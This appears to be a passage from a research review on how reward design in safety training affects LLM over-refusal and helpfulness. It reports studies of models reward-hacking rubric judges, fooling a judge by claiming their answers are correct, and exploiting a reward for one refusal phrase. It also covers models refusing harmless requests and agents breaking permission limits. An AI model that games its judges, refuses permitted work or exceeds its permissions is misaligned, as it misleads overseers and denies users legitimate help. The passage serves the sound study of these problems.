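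The study also tested a smoother reward by itself. With the yes-or-no score, 92% of Llama's groups of eight replies to harmful prompts earned identical rewards, so they gave no learning signal. Using probabilities instead lowered that share to between 70% and 75%. Llama became safer on average, but it didn't clearly refuse fewer harmless requests. However, the smoother score graded only harm, so it gave no extra credit for partial help.

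### Other ways to combine safety and help

Several other rewards from 2026 add separate scores for safety and helpfulness instead of multiplying them. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives 0.5 for a safe reply to a sensitive prompt and another 1 for answering instead of refusing. A refusal earns 0.5 and a safe answer earns 1.5. But if the two scores are simply added, an unsafe answer would earn 1, twice as much as a refusal, whereas OpenAI's reward would give it 0 because it multiplies the scores.

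The effect of a reward that adds several terms also depends on their weights. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a reward for models that read images and text. It gives points for safety and helpfulness and deducts points for refusing a harmless request. When the weights on safety and over-refusal were about equal, the model swung between refusing too much and giving unsafe help. The researchers then made the safety weight much larger.

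Some methods do not change the reward. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) alters a model's internal signals while it writes, so that its reply to a harmful request begins as a refusal and then offers a safe alternative. The model can do this without further training, which suggests that it already had the ability but rarely used it.

### Fooling the helpfulness judge

Rewarding helpfulness gives a model a new score to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to meet checklists of criteria for medical answers, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They then had three stronger judges recheck the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit. All three rejected 39% of those criteria at first and 65% by the end of training. With a stronger judge in training, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

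In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model learned to exploit its judge simply by claiming that its answers were correct. The answers scored 0.83 with the original judge and 0.42 after researchers told the judge not to reward such claims. Neither study involved safety training, but the same trick could raise h in OpenAI's product. A model could then earn a high reward for safe answers that only look useful, which would replace refusal with another kind of unhelpfulness.

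### Do partial answers leak harm?

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version. They sorted the replies to dual-use prompts by type, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged their safety:

| Type of reply | Share of replies | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of the original request | 22% | 58% |
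| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer | 22% | 52% |

Leaving out the practical steps didn't make an answer safe, because a general discussion can still reveal a weak point or explain how an attack works. The comparison may exaggerate the danger of general answers, since models may give them for the riskiest prompts. On dual-use prompts, the judge's harm ratings also differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points on a 0–3 scale.

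Under the product reward, a partial answer worth 0.6 that is unsafe 58% of the time earns about 0.25 on average, barely more than the 0.2 for a bare refusal. If it is unsafe 19% of the time, it earns about 0.49. An accurate safety judge would therefore steer the model towards safer versions of the task. If the judge missed the leaks, the answer would earn 0.6 in both cases.

OpenAI's own results suggest that GPT-5's remaining unsafe replies are less serious than o3's. On the biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Uppaal and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness, but only 0.56 out of 1. When asked separately, GPT-5.4 could often identify that a prompt it had answered unsafely called for a limited answer or a refusal.

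### A better objective or a way out of a trap?

A smoother reward could reduce over-refusal by helping a trapped model escape, or by no longer favouring refusal. The experiments mostly support the second explanation. The chatbot that refused everything had a reward model that barely distinguished refusal from help, and correcting that reward model was enough to stop the blanket refusals.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar comparison using models that answer questions about images. One reward scored only the form of the reply and strongly favoured refusal. Another also compared the reply with a reference answer. A larger model judged how often the trained models exploited the reward instead of doing the task. Switching to the second reward cut that rate from 43% to 26% in the smallest model (2 billion parameters) and from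 18% to 12% in the largest (32 billion). Average quality fell under the first reward and rose under the second at every size.

They also tried an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and deducted 1 point for anything else. The smallest model exploited this reward in about two-thirds of its replies when trained with RLOO, the method that raised the reward fastest, and in about half when trained with the slower GRPO. Yao and colleagues warn that more exploration can help a model find better ways to exploit a flawed reward. Better search would help a trapped model, but it would only help a model learn to refuse sooner if the reward favours refusal.

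A smooth reward isn't always necessary, either. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes agents that had to complete tasks without exceeding their permissions. An agent that complied kept its full reward for the task, and one that broke a rule lost points regardless of how serious the violation was. Under restricted permissions, agents completed the task safely in 92% of attempts after this training, up from 73% before. Agents trained on the task reward alone did so in 25%. The all-or-nothing penalty didn't make these agents give up, but they already succeeded within the rules most of the time before this training. The penalty might have affected an agent that rarely succeeded differently.

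Some judges produce scores that could trap a model in over-refusal. In an example from *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge instructed to prefer help in borderline cases compared four replies to a harmless request. The best answer used the files available to the agent and earned 2.5 points. A refusal earned 2.0, more than either of the two vaguer answers, so a model that could write only vague answers would score higher by refusing. Giving enough credit to weak but honest attempts would remove this incentive. This is a single example, and nobody has shown that such scores are common enough to make a whole model overcautious.

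Researchers could run a more direct test by using the old refusal-training reward to score both of OpenAI's controlled models on their replies to harmless prompts. If the safe-completion model scored higher, that would show that the refusal-trained model had missed a better policy under the reward it was trained on.
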